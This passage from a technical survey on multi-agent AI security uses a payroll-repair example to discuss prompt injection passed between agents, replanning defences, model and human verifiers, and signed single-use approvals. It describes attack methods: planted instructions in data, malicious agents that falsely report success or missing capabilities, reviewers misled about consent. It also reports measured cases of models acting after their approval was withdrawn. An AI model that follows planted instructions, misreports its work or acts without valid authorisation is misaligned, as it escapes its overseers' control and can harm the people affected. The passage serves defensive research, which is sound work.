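CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL keeps this text away from the planners of the database agent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treats the whole request as its user's instructions. The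 notification agent's planner reads the planted text and adds the email to its plan.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models:

| Protection | Average attack success |
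|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents involved boundary laundering. However, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so this test can't show whether multi-CaMeL helps it. The attacks also did not adapt to the defences. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

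The payroll proposal could make untrusted text look trusted in the same way. If the planner copies a line from the error log into the reason field, a verifier that is a model may read an outsider's instruction in that line as part of the planner's request. The company could replace the free text with a list of permitted reasons and give the verifier the log separately, marked as untrusted.

### When the task changes midway

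Suppose the payroll department approves the repair, but the database rejects the new codes until someone adds them to a second table. If the plan is fixed, the repair stops there because the planner did not request access to that table.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that such changes are normal. In one of their examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent is allowed to read the source code, but it discovers that the evidence is in a production log it has no permission to open. Only that log can show which files it needs next. They add that just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so the benchmark makes fixed plans look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, supports this. Most of the defences that let GPT-4o complete more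 than half of its AgentDojo tasks scored well below the undefended model on AgentDyn.

Letting the planner read what went wrong brings back the original danger. The database error might quote a field in which a stranger wrote that the repair also requires write access to bank details. After reading it, the planner could produce a correctly typed proposal for that access. The second plan lacks the protection the first one had, because the planner wrote the first before reading any such text.

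At a minimum, the new permission needs a new proposal and a new approval. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model judging the change should see only a structured record of the task and the proposed difference, without the text that prompted it. This makes it harder for an attacker to instruct the judge. But the attacker may still have chosen the change, and the judge has less information to detect that. Their paper is a position paper and does not test the idea.

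### Replanning from a fixed list of reasons

In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets agents report a problem without writing to the planner. An agent that fails picks one or more reasons from a fixed list of 13, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The planner receives those reasons, the original request and its own earlier plans, but no text from any agent. A failure report therefore carries at most 13 bits, apart from what its timing reveals.

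The planner can then repair the plan with seven operations. It can run a step again, reword it, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add or remove a step, or change which earlier results a step receives. Completed steps stay as they are. Ordinary code checks the new plan, including this rule for the permissions Cⱼ of each step j:

Cⱼ ⊆ C_T ∪ Xⱼ.

C_T is the set of permissions the user allowed for the whole task. Xⱼ contains any extra permissions the user authorised for that step and that agent, and it starts empty. If the planner wants a permission outside both sets, the system asks the user. If the user refuses, the system rejects the repair and bars the planner from proposing it again for the same failure. If another agent takes over the step, it does not inherit the extra permissions.

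Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require replanning. For the attacks, they replaced the agent that reads files with a malicious one. Magentic-One, one of the systems they compared, lets its orchestrator read every reply and change the plan freely. ControlValve adds limits that it derives from the task beforehand. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks blocked |
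|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% |
| Kaer with written failure reports | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% |

The first two rows differ only in what the planner reads after a failure, so the fixed list accounts for the extra attacks blocked. Whether the list also reduces task success is less certain. With Sol, written reports led to seven more successes than the list in 70 runs, but with the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra they led to four fewer. Kaer has trouble when a repair depends on a detail such as where the missing data is, because no reason on the list can convey it. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kaer completed only 41.4% of tasks, the lowest of all the systems. In about a third of the failures, every agent reported success although the result was wrong, so replanning never began.

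Most of the attacks that beat Kaer avoided replanning. The malicious agent reported success and hid an instruction in its output, which the next agent obeyed. Another attack, in which the malicious agent did no work and reported "Done", succeeded in 34% of runs with Sol. When the researchers had a model check each output, the share of attacks blocked rose from 86.6% to 96.8% in runs where the malicious agent always reported success.

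A fixed list also can't prevent false reports. The malicious agent could claim that it lacked a capability, and the planner would give its step to another agent, as the attacker wanted. This worked in 23% of runs with Sol. A hijacked payroll executor could make the same claim to prompt a request for wider access. The person deciding would then see a well-formed proposal based on a false report. None of the 14 attacks in the experiment was designed to get the user to grant an extra permission, so the results don't show how often people would do so.

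Who approves the request also matters. Kaer sends it to the user who set the task. For the payroll repair, that would be the engineer who runs the maintenance agent. That engineer should not be able to approve the agent's access to payroll data, so the request should go to the payroll verifier instead.

### Harmful plans and poisoned values

CaMeL, Kaer and Dongol's proof all treat the planner as trusted. They protect it from other people's text but don't guard against its own mistakes. A payroll planner that has read nothing malicious might still propose access to the whole database because that is simpler than listing three records. The agents in MASDRIFT took reserved actions without any planted text, so this isn't a remote possibility. Del Rosario and colleagues warn that models can write plans that look sound but rest on false assumptions, and recommend that in high-risk work an expert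 approve the plan before any step runs. Without such a check, taking away the planner's tools achieves little, because the executor will do whatever the planner wrote.

A good plan can also go wrong if it uses the wrong values. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet of flowers. The agent looks up the price online, and a malicious page gives an inflated figure. A CaMeL policy for payments checks that the recipient came from the user, but not where the amount came from, so the agent pays Joe too much while following the plan exactly. The same policy is too strict for other payments, and would block a genuine bill if the account details were in an email instead of the user's request.

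In the payroll repair, a poisoned log could make the quarantined model return the wrong record numbers. Every step would match the plan, and the new codes would come from the tax office's list, but the executor would change the wrong employees' records. The company can have ordinary code find the payroll records with codes in the outdated format and reject any proposal that names a record outside that set. It can't require the user to supply the record numbers, because the user doesn't know them.

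## The verifier: what makes a second judgement independent

A careful planner can still produce a harmful proposal, for example if a poisoned log puts the wrong employees' records into the payroll repair. The verifier exists to catch such proposals, but it needs more than its own credential to do this well. It must judge by standards the planner did not set, and it must not make too many of the same mistakes as the planner.

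### Correct work and authorised work

Developers use the word "verifier" for two jobs. One is to check that work is correct, for example that a program passes its tests. The other is to authorise an action, which means deciding whether it may happen. A payroll repair could convert every tax code correctly and still be unauthorised because an auditor had frozen the records.

VeriMAP is a system for checking correctness in which the planner writes the checks. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how it works:

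1. The planner divides a task into smaller steps.
2. For each step, it writes checks on the result, either as short Python tests or as written instructions for a language model.
3. An executor carries out the step.
4. The verifier runs the checks, and the step fails if any check fails.
5. If the step keeps failing, the planner writes a new plan.

The planner is well placed to write these checks because it also defines what the later steps need. On a set of hard programming tasks, VeriMAP solved 40.5%, compared with 28.4% for a similar system whose verifier had only each step's instruction to check against. That simpler verifier passed wrong work in all of the 71.6% of tasks that its system got wrong. VeriMAP's checks passed wrong work in 23.0% of tasks, but they also rejected correct work in 21.6%, which the simpler verifier never did. VeriMAP's checks were much weaker on competition mathematics,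 where they passed wrong work in 55.4% of tasks, almost all of the 58.8% that the system got wrong.

Letting the planner write the checks is a flaw when they are used for authorisation. If the payroll planner decided that its repair required a higher salary for one employee, it could write a check that the salary had gone up, and the verifier would confirm that it had. The planner controls the verifier's standards, so the effective cut is 1. VeriMAP also checks results after the executor has finished, which is too late to stop a payment. The company could still use the planner's tests as evidence that a repair works, as long as the payroll department sets the conditions for approving it.

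### What the verifier should read

An authorising verifier needs the exact proposal, the policy, and facts it has looked up itself. For the payroll repair, it should compare the proposed codes with the tax office's list instead of relying on the planner's summary. It should not receive the planner's argument that the repair is urgent.

Anthropic applied part of this idea in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model, instead of the user, approves each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's comments so that the agent can't argue, for example, that the user implicitly approved an action earlier. It also removes tool outputs, where hostile text usually enters. In Anthropic's tests, putting the comments and outputs back made the reviewer worse at catching unauthorised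 actions. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest unauthorised actions, but it blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

Removing this text also removes evidence. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer in Codex's equivalent feature, Auto-review, does receive relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. This gives it more evidence, but also exposes it to more text that might mislead it.

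Ordinary code can give the reviewer facts without exposing it to the agent's account of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving the reviewer details such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would destroy uncommitted work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested the reviewer by inserting attacks into real coding sessions. After improvements, mainly this extra context, the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. L3M's reviewer has no tools for such checks.

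The requester must also be unable to edit the verifier's instructions. Codex users can replace the reviewer's policy in a local configuration file, although a company's central policy takes precedence. If the agent could write to that file, it could change its own reviewer's instructions. The payroll verifier's policy should therefore be stored where neither the maintenance agent nor its engineer can change it.

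Delegation can have the same effect without any change to the policy, because the sub-agent's reviewer would treat the first agent's instruction as a user's request. Anthropic therefore reviews the instruction at the handoff, before it looks like a request from the user. It reviews again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it, but this second review can only add a warning.

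### When two verifiers miss the same request

A second verifier helps only by catching bad requests that the first one misses. Suppose two verifiers each approve 10% of bad requests, and the gate requires both approvals. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of bad requests pass the gate (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if they tend to miss the same requests, more than 1% pass.

Let p be the share of bad requests that each verifier misses, and r the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always coincide. By definition,

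r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

so

P(both miss) = p² + r p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Bad requests that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the two verifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier catches fewer than half of the first one's misses. Requiring both approvals also blocks more good requests. If each verifier wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, and these errors have the same correlation, the two together block 7.4%.

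Language models share many mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. In a comparison of 349 models on different questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

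Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, even after correcting for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are unrelated.

The most recent evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were uncorrelated.

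In these tests, choosing a less capable second model made errors more independent, while choosing a different provider made little difference. Errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open-weight models. The small models were wrong about a third of the time. Even so, if one were paired with a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong about 3.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the pair would refuse many more good requests, since both must approve. This calculation is only an illustration, because the models were comparing answers, not approving actions.

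### Why more votes help so little

A company might try to solve the problem by asking many models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. He measured how many unrelated judges would provide as much information as a panel of k judges with an average error correlation of φ:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

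Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes made little difference.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result in a specialist field. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

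An approval policy could let any verifier block a request instead of taking a majority vote, so that a bad request would pass only if every verifier missed it. Each of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on about a third of questions, but all nine were wrong together on only 5.1%. However, all nine were right on only 29%, so a rule requiring unanimous approval could block a large share of good requests. Some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect real ambiguity, since Kohli chose questions on which people often disagreed and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

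None of these experiments used permission requests, so the payroll company would need to measure its own verifiers. It could give both the same set of known bad requests and count how many both miss. If a verifier misses one in ten, a hundred requests would give only about ten misses, too few to estimate the overlap well. For a larger panel, the average correlation between votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which a group of judges failed together on some questions. Adding more of these questions made the panel's decisions less reliable, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

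Checking against outside evidence can catch mistakes that separate models share. For example, two models that misremember the same tax rule can correct the mistake by looking up the current rules. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this to panels that judge factual claims without sources. It estimates when the panel's agreement is likely to be a shared mistake and sends those "accept" decisions to be checked against evidence.

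### Reviewing one's own proposal

If the planner and verifier use the same model, the company should at least give them separate conversations. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rated the same action when it appeared in a new conversation as something to review, and when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn and the user then asked how risky or correct it was. The models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own.

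In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code written after a prompt injection. Ratings also became less informative. In a coding test, the model rated a working piece of code above a broken one 99% of the time when it rated them in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Letting the model reason more did not consistently help.

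Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference by itself. The effect came mainly from the action's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually generated the action. A company that tests its verifier on prepared examples could therefore overestimate how well the verifier will judge its own model's proposals. Starting a new conversation for each review adds little overhead and avoids the arrangement that caused the problem.

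Evidence that models generally prefer their own output is weaker than it once looked. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) re-examined four earlier studies in which models chose between their own answer and another. A model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it might choose its own wrong answer because it is unsure. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer. Judges often chose that answer too, and this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Some models still clearly preferred their own answers.

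The direction of the bias also varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer, and three showed no clear preference.

Studies disagree about how much hiding the author's identity reduces a judge's bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a selection. When selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as someone else's, whoever had actually made them. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias.

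One possible explanation is that the medical answers showed a model's writing style and Chae and colleagues' selections did not. If so, hiding the planner's identity should work better for a typed proposal than for a long written argument.

Using a different model does not remove every bias of this kind, because a judge will accept a mistake that it shares with the model it is marking. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

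### Automatic approval in coding agents

Claude Code and Codex now use model reviewers at scale. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026.

In auto mode, fixed rules allow safe actions such as reading files and editing the project's own code. The reviewer handles the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the second checks the same material with more reasoning. The second stage can only release actions that the first would have stopped, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. In Anthropic's tests, false alarms fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while misses on real unauthorised actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

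In OpenAI's Auto-review system, Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any request to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that OpenAI separated the two because the main agent is trained to finish the user's task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

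| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |
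| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% refused, rightly or wrongly |

Each company used its own tests, so these figures don't show which reviewer is better. The 17% rests on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers three kinds of prompt injection. Across all kinds, including those that delete or alter data, the miss rate was 9.8%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed actions were not serious enough to block.

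Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much auto mode helped. It provides more evidence about Auto-review, because 19.0% of attacks succeeded against Sol without it. OpenAI has since released a new version.

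In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic found no fix to the instructions whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A verifier could make the same mistake by treating a payroll officer's "looks sensible" as an approval.

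Both reviewers stand in for the user's approval, which limits their use in the payroll repair. They judge mainly whether the user wanted an action, and OpenAI's reviewer will approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. An engineer's clear instruction to change a salary could therefore make approval more likely, even though the engineer has no right to authorise the change. Some prohibitions do override the user. For example, auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company. A payroll verifier's whole policy would need to override the user in this way and rely on the payroll department's authority instead.

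Neither reviewer can judge an action that is never sent to it. Trębacz and colleagues found that many users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. One configuration file gave standing permission to start a second copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is running, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these rules is incomplete.

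### People who approve by habit

Human verifiers who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out how often people notice a dangerous request, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

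The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also became less careful as they worked, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A second verifier has to be accurate as well as independent. The two verifiers' misses were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.09 by the definition above, but requiring both approvals would have helped very little because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

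The testers were not protecting their own code or company, and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its analysis of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

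People seem to pay more attention when there is more to decide. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of them may reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because they are worried about safety. Even so, a payroll officer is more likely to read one complete proposal than fifty separate requests to run commands.

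### Rules, models and people

Each kind of verifier tends to fail in a different way:

| Verifier | Main strength | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Give the same answer every time, whatever the planner argues | Miss anything their authors did not foresee |
| Model | Can interpret a request in its context | Can misread consent, believe hostile text or repeat the planner's mistake |
| Person | Has real authority and knows things that are not in the file | Stops reading after many routine requests |

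Fixed rules work best for questions with an exact answer, such as whether a proposal names only records with outdated codes. They become a problem when people trying to avoid interruptions write them too broadly. Models can handle requests that no one anticipated, but OpenAI cautions that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. People can take responsibility for a decision and ask a colleague about something odd, if they have time to look.

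Because their weaknesses differ, a company can use all three in order of cost. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this arrangement on OpenAI's own network. Rules let Codex contact expected sites and stop it from contacting known bad ones, and only unfamiliar sites require approval. For the payroll repair, rules could reject any proposal that touches a salary or bank account, and a model could compare the rest with the tax office's list. A payroll officer would then decide on the few proposals that passed both checks.

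The model in this arrangement can refuse a proposal, but its approval does not replace the officer's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To check whether the officer is still reading the proposals, the company could occasionally show her a harmful one, much as the research vendor did, and have the gate block it whatever she decides.

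## The executor: running only what was approved

After the payroll officer approves the tax-code repair, the executor must make the change she approved, to the records she approved, and only once. Her review offers little protection if the planner can swap the repair afterwards or reuse the approval next week.

### One approval from issue to use

The officer's approval is a signed record. For the payroll repair, it might look like this:

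| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approval number | 4471 |
| Action | Digest of the exact request |
| Target | Tax-code table, records 2041, 2077 and 2113, version 7 |
| Proposed by | Maintenance agent |
| Carried out by | Payroll executor |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after signing |
| Signature | Payroll officer |

A digest is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a string of bytes. Changing one character of the request changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second request with the same digest.

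*SecureClaw* gives a formula for this. Let ρ be the complete request, including the type of action, the caller, the session, the inputs and context such as the recipient or the version of a record. Trusted code fills in the caller, session and context, so the agent can't misstate them. The digest is then

h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)).

Canon writes the fields in a fixed form, so the same request always produces the same bytes. HMAC-SHA256 computes a digest that depends on a secret key k, which the agent doesn't have. The executor has k because it needs to recompute h, so a correct digest doesn't prove that anyone approved the request. The officer's signature proves her approval. If she signs with a private key and the executor holds only the matching public key, the executor can check her approvals but can't create one.

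The approval then passes through these steps:

1. Trusted code puts the planner's proposal into the fixed form and computes its digest.
2. The officer reviews the proposal in that form and signs the record.
3. The executor computes the digest again, from the request it is about to carry out.
4. It compares the two digests and checks the signature, the target and the expiry time.
5. It checks that nobody has used approval 4471 before, and marks it as used.
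6. It makes the change.
7. It logs the approval number, the digest and the result.

SecureClaw's executor is ordinary code and the only component that can call outside services, so it also serves as the gate. If the payroll executor is an agent, the gate in front of the database has to make these checks itself, because a model might skip them.

The executor refuses the request if any check fails. It also refuses if it can't complete a check, for example because the list of used approvals is unavailable, which engineers call failing closed. Failing closed can leave legitimate work unfinished, so SecureClaw returns a hint from a fixed set, such as to save a draft and ask for approval. In a sample of 50 tasks under attack, these hints raised the completion rate from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

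SecureClaw also reports a test of 25 ways to get an action past the executor, including altered requests, reused approvals and approvals from another session. The executor refused all 25 and accepted all four legitimate requests. Because the system's developers chose the attacks, the test shows that the checks work as designed but doesn't rule out that other attacks would succeed.

### Approving a description

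Suppose a repair is too unusual for the fixed list of operations, so the planner writes a script called "fix_codes". The officer reads it, finds nothing wrong and approves "run fix_codes". Before the executor runs it, someone who has hijacked the planner adds a line that sends an employee's salary to a different bank account. The script has the same name, so the approval still appears to cover it. If the officer had signed a digest of the script's bytes, the added line would have changed the digest and the executor would have refused to run it. In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues use a digest to identify the finished program when it passes from the builder to the runner.

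The executor must also run the same copy that it checked. If it checks a file in a shared folder and then reopens it to run it, the planner could replace the file in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Copying the file to a place where the planner can't write, and then checking and running that copy, prevents it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on this problem in agents. One of them found it in ten open-source browser agents, where it arises because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

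Commercial products have had similar flaws. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product ran something that the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after something the approval depended on, such as a script or a policy, had changed. The advisories show that these failures happen in deployed software, but not how often.

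A digest covers only the data used to compute it. Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that tying an approval to one agent, one session and one exact tool call stopped other agents and sessions from reusing it, but did not stop side effects that the approved command triggered elsewhere on the computer.

A digest also doesn't improve a poor approval. Four of 629 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against SecureClaw. In all four, the policy approved the harmful action and the executor carried it out exactly as approved. This usually happened because the policy permitted a type of action without specifying who could receive the result.

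### Approvals that work only once

Suppose the company owes an employee £200 in overtime, and the officer approves a request to add it to her next salary. If the approval can be reused until it expires, the planner could have the executor add £200 ten times. Each request would match the approved one byte for byte, and the log would show a valid approval for every payment, even though the officer made only one decision. An expiry time limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because an agent can send many requests in thirty minutes.

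To enforce single use, the executor needs a list of used approvals that the planner can't edit. *Agenra* has an optional mode that works this way and marks each approval as used before it calls the tool. If an agent prepares an identical message again, that message needs a new approval.

The order of these steps matters if the executor crashes. If it pays the employee first and crashes before marking the approval as used, it may pay her again when it restarts. If it marks the approval first and crashes before paying, she isn't paid and the officer has to approve the payment again. She will probably complain about a missing payment, but nobody may notice a duplicate.

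Santos-Grueiro's system avoids this choice by having the database record the payment and the use of the approval in a single transaction, so either both happen or neither does. This also prevents two copies of the executor from using the same approval at the same moment.

### Approvals that lapse before use

The officer might withdraw her approval before the executor uses it. The digest would still match, and so would the version number of the payroll records. Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's human-approval feature nor OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, checks whether an approval still stands before running the action.

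Could the agent notice the change itself? Santos-Grueiro gave five models a set of tasks in which someone withdrew the approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while the agent was working. The instructions allowed the agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each model went ahead without valid approval when nothing blocked it:

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
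|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice. In another set of runs, Santos-Grueiro gave the agents no notice but let them use a tool to check the current status. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and went ahead without valid approval in only two. Fable used it in 13 of 27 runs and went ahead without valid approval in 17. Sonnet used it in 12 of 36 runs and went ahead without valid approval in 22. Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests.

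Without a notice or the status tool, the agents could not discover some of the changes. When they could have discovered a change by rereading the record, every model still went ahead in more than half of the cases.

The service that makes a change can check whether the approval is still valid when it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this on coding tasks in which someone silently withdrew permission to publish to the live site. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published there in all 12 runs without the check and in none with it. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, they instead published to a test site, which they had separate permission to use. The release instructions mentioned this alternative, so agents might not find one as easily in other settings. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

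Checking again can still go wrong if the service combines parts of different approvals. Suppose the officer signs approval A for version 7 of the payroll records. The records change to version 8, so she signs approval B for the new version, then withdraws it. The service might check separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval covers version 8. A passes the first check and B passes the second, even though no valid approval covers the current records.

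The error lies in the order of two logical terms. If c stands for a condition and J for an approval, the careless check requires

∀c ∃J such that J meets c,

which means that some approval meets each condition. The correct check requires

∃J ∀c such that J meets c,

which means that a single approval meets them all.

When separate systems hold the approvals and the payroll records, the database can't confirm that an approval is still valid at the moment it makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a reservation, a short-lived pass that works once and only for that exact change. The officer can't withdraw a reservation, so the company has to accept a short delay before withdrawing an approval takes full effect. If reservations last τ seconds and each system's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the executor can use one at most τ + 2ε seconds after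 the approval system issues it. With 30-second reservations and clocks accurate to one second, the delay is at most 32 seconds.

### A test with four roles

In September 2026, a researcher working alone published a test of an executor with most of these checks. A planner drafted actions, and a policy gate with 17 rules marked each one "allow", "ask" or "deny". The executor checked the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviewed the log. The gate was ordinary code, but it did part of a verifier's job because it assessed the actions.

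The researcher assumed that the planner was hostile. It could disguise its commands, alter a file after approval, and forge or reuse approvals, but it couldn't change the gate, the policy or the log. The test had 313 cases:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
| Dangerous operations in disguise | 122 |
| Altered actions and misused approvals | 31 |
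| Faults, such as a missing policy or a log that can't be written | 32 |

The disguises expressed a forbidden operation in a form that a simple text check might miss. Five of them could not have run on any system, so the main measure of attack success uses the other 117.

After an "ask", the system normally waited for a person to answer and treated silence as a refusal. For the main results, the researcher pessimistically counted every unanswered request as carried out, as if the agent had approved it itself. The figures therefore measure how well the system works when "ask" leads to no independent check.

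The researcher compared eight versions of the system. These five show how the results changed as the researcher added protections:

| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that check the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full set of roles and rules | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
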